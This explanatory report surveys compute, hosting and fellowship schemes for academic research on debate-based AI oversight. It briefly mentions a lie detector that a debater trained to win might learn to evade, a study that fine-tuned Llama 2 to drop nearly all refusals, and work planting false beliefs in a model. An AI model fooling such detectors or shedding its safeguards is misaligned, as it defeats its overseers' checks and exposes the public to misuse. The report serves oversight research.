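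The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, has a cluster reserved for safety research. CAIS says that the cluster has 256 A100 GPUs and a support team, and that it is free to use. An A100 has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, depending on the version, so training every parameter of the large Qwen model would take between 47 and 94 of them. The cluster could support debate training on a scale that few universities can afford. However, CAIS accepts new outside applicants only if they already have a grant for safety research from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Approved users may also have to wait, because the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. CAIS warns in its *New Project Approval Form* that reserving GPUs can be impossible in the weeks before conference deadlines.

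None of the eight projects that CAIS describes in detail tests debate, amplification or sandwiching, but one could help a debate judge. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues built a lie detector that asks a language model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and uses the answers to determine whether it lied. The detector works on models told to give false information, as dishonest debaters are in most experiments. CAIS calls it highly accurate, but a debater trained to win might learn to answer such questions as an honest model would.

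Some universities lend hardware to their own staff. For 2026, Harvard's Kempner Institute offers the university's faculty up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, according to the Harvard Gazette. The maximum is about 46,000 GPU-hours, which is enough for many runs with a model of a few billion parameters, but researchers at less wealthy universities have no equivalent.

### Looking inside a model that someone else runs

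The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), another NSF project, hosts large open-weight models and lets outside researchers read and change their internal activity without loading the models on their own hardware. The largest model it advertises is Llama 3.1 405B, which would need at least 11 H100s, more than a typical academic has.

The researcher installs NNsight, a free software package, and writes a short program that names the part of the model she wants to record or alter. The package turns these instructions into what *NNsight and NDIF* calls an intervention graph, a description of the experiment that is separate from the running model. NDIF carries out the instructions on its own GPUs and returns the results. Many researchers can share one loaded copy of the model, which makes the service much cheaper than giving each of them a cluster.

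NDIF offers a free key and hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1, along with DeepSeek-R1 models. The range of sizes is useful for oversight research because an outside group could test whether the method that Carro and colleagues used to plant false beliefs in Llama 3.1 8B works better on a much larger Llama. The group could also compare a debater's internal activity when it defends a true answer and when it defends a false one.

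NDIF's largest Llama model dates from 2024 and is much worse at arguing than current frontier models. The service is also built for running models, not for long reinforcement-learning runs, so researchers can use it to study a debater but not to train one to win.

Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, started a service in 2026 that suits experiments that don't require looking inside the model. Lab Manager's *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science* reports that it runs Gemma, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Authorised researchers, including those at universities, can sign in with their institution's credentials. Because the models' weights are public, a later group can repeat an experiment elsewhere if the service closes.

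### Fellowships that bring researchers closer to a company

The schemes with the clearest record in scalable oversight lend people as well as equipment. Anthropic's fellowship programme, for example, contributed to the studies by Wen and colleagues and by Ye and Benton. The funding-listings website Granted puts the programme's computing budget at about $60,000 per fellow for four months. If that estimate is right, one fellow's budget could have paid for Wen and colleagues' $18,000 search three times.

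Fellows can also work with people who have access to the company's own systems. Both studies included work on closed Claude models that an academic with only API credits could not have done.

OpenAI started a similar programme in September 2026, running until February 2027. OpenAI (2026) lists the oversight of AI agents among its priorities. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support, API credits and guidance from the company's staff, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that they get no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They are therefore likely to depend on the public API or open-weight models, as they would at a university, though with more funding and better guidance.

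### What the schemes leave out

Researchers can borrow enough to prompt closed models and train open ones, but not to train the newest closed models freely. Anthropic offers no fine-tuning through its own API and refers researchers to a preview on Amazon's cloud service, which Anthropic's credits don't cover. The preview, announced in 2024, was for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model several generations old. OpenAI's scheme lets recipients spend credits on any public model but doesn't guarantee that they can fine-tune it, let alone reward it for beating their own judge.

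None of the schemes lends the weights of a closed model. NDIF and Argonne host models that anyone can already download, so they only save researchers from needing their own hardware. Someone who wants to know whether Claude represents a claim as false while arguing for it still has to work at Anthropic or with someone who does.

Training data is equally hard to get. NAIRR helps researchers find scientific datasets, but these aren't the texts companies used to train their models. Researchers therefore can't look up whether the test questions were in a debater model's training data. They can write new questions after the model's release if the model can't search for the answers online. However, writing hard questions with reliable answers takes experts' time.

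Access to unreleased models is rare. Anthropic gives it only to a very small number of partners that test models before release. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for access to the company's next frontier models. OpenAI's standing credit scheme covers only public models. If a company releases a new model only to selected customers, researchers with ordinary research credits have to wait until it becomes generally available.

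For most oversight experiments, that wait matters less than the lack of training access. A debate between older models can still show whether a judge benefits from a critic. A version of a current model from before its honesty training would be more valuable, but Anthropic's credit scheme excludes non-standard models, so academics can't get one through it.

### Misuse, and a possible middle way

OpenAI and Anthropic say they keep weights closed partly to prevent misuse, and one of the projects on the CAIS cluster supports that reasoning. With a few hundred dollars, Gade, Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. Anyone who has the weights of a stronger model could attempt the same, and the developer can't take back a copy once someone else has it. Because the researchers removed the safeguards by fine-tuning, the result is also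 a reason to restrict fine-tuning services.

Researchers at Bau Lab, the group behind NDIF, argue that a company could let outsiders study a model's internal activity without releasing the weights. The model would stay on the company's own computers, where outsiders could run approved kinds of experiment, as they do on open models through NDIF. The company could log every request.

This would let researchers inspect a model without making it easy to steal. Some risk would remain, because someone who can alter a model's internal activity may be able to switch off its refusals, and enough detailed measurements might help a rival copy it. A company could limit both risks by admitting only known researchers and capping how much data they take out. Oversight experiments on mathematics or short stories should be among the easier ones to approve, because they need no dangerous knowledge from the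 model.

Misuse is a weaker reason for some other restrictions. For example, a list of the public benchmarks in a model's training data would not help anyone build a weapon. Commercial secrecy and the legal risks that Bucknall and Trager identified are more likely reasons for withholding it.

### Objections to relying on the companies

Critics of company-run access say that limited access makes research harder to reproduce and prevents outsiders from checking how a system behaves. Anthropic partly addresses the reproduction problem by giving API users access to certain retired models in special cases, at the normal price and through a separate application. Another group could then rerun an old debate experiment with the original models, but only if Anthropic still offers them and approves the request. Free credits don't make reproduction easier, and may make it harder if they lead researchers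 to choose a closed model where an open one would have been adequate.

Critics also object that researchers will come to depend on one supplier. Unnamed analysts told IBTimes UK that OpenAI's free accounts were a way to attract scientists before rivals did and to learn from how they work. OpenAI reserves the right to study how participants use ChatGPT, though by default it doesn't train on their data. The company replies that its strategy is to give researchers tools and let them choose the problems. It has committed more than $250 million to outside science through 2027, and critics have not shown that the money came with conditions on what recipients may conclude.

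Dependence is easier to avoid in debate research than in many other fields. The protocol consists mostly of prompts, and a group can send the same prompts to models from several companies, as Carro and colleagues did with their judges, which also makes the finding more general. A group that trains models has less freedom because it must build its software around one set of weights, but it has those weights on its own disk. Public schemes only partly reduce this dependence. NAIRR relies on more than 25 private partners, according to NSF, and these have included OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia.

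The companies also decide who gets in. They consider an eligible applicant's research question when they award credits, but not when they use a lottery or a queue, as OpenAI did for its ChatGPT accounts. Anthropic supports topics that it considers a high priority and can reject an application for any reason. It gives no explanation because, it says, it couldn't sustain a free programme of this size if it answered everyone. A rejected applicant can still buy the same API access, so rejection rarely rules out an experiment costing a few hundred dollars.

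The choice of who gets access matters more where researchers can't buy a substitute. Researchers who work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that colleague to seek an exemption from the usage policy. Similar ties gave the two fellowship studies access to Claude's training systems, which improved the studies. But an academic who wants to test whether a company's own oversight method fails has to find someone inside the company willing to help, and has no public scheme to turn to if nobody is.
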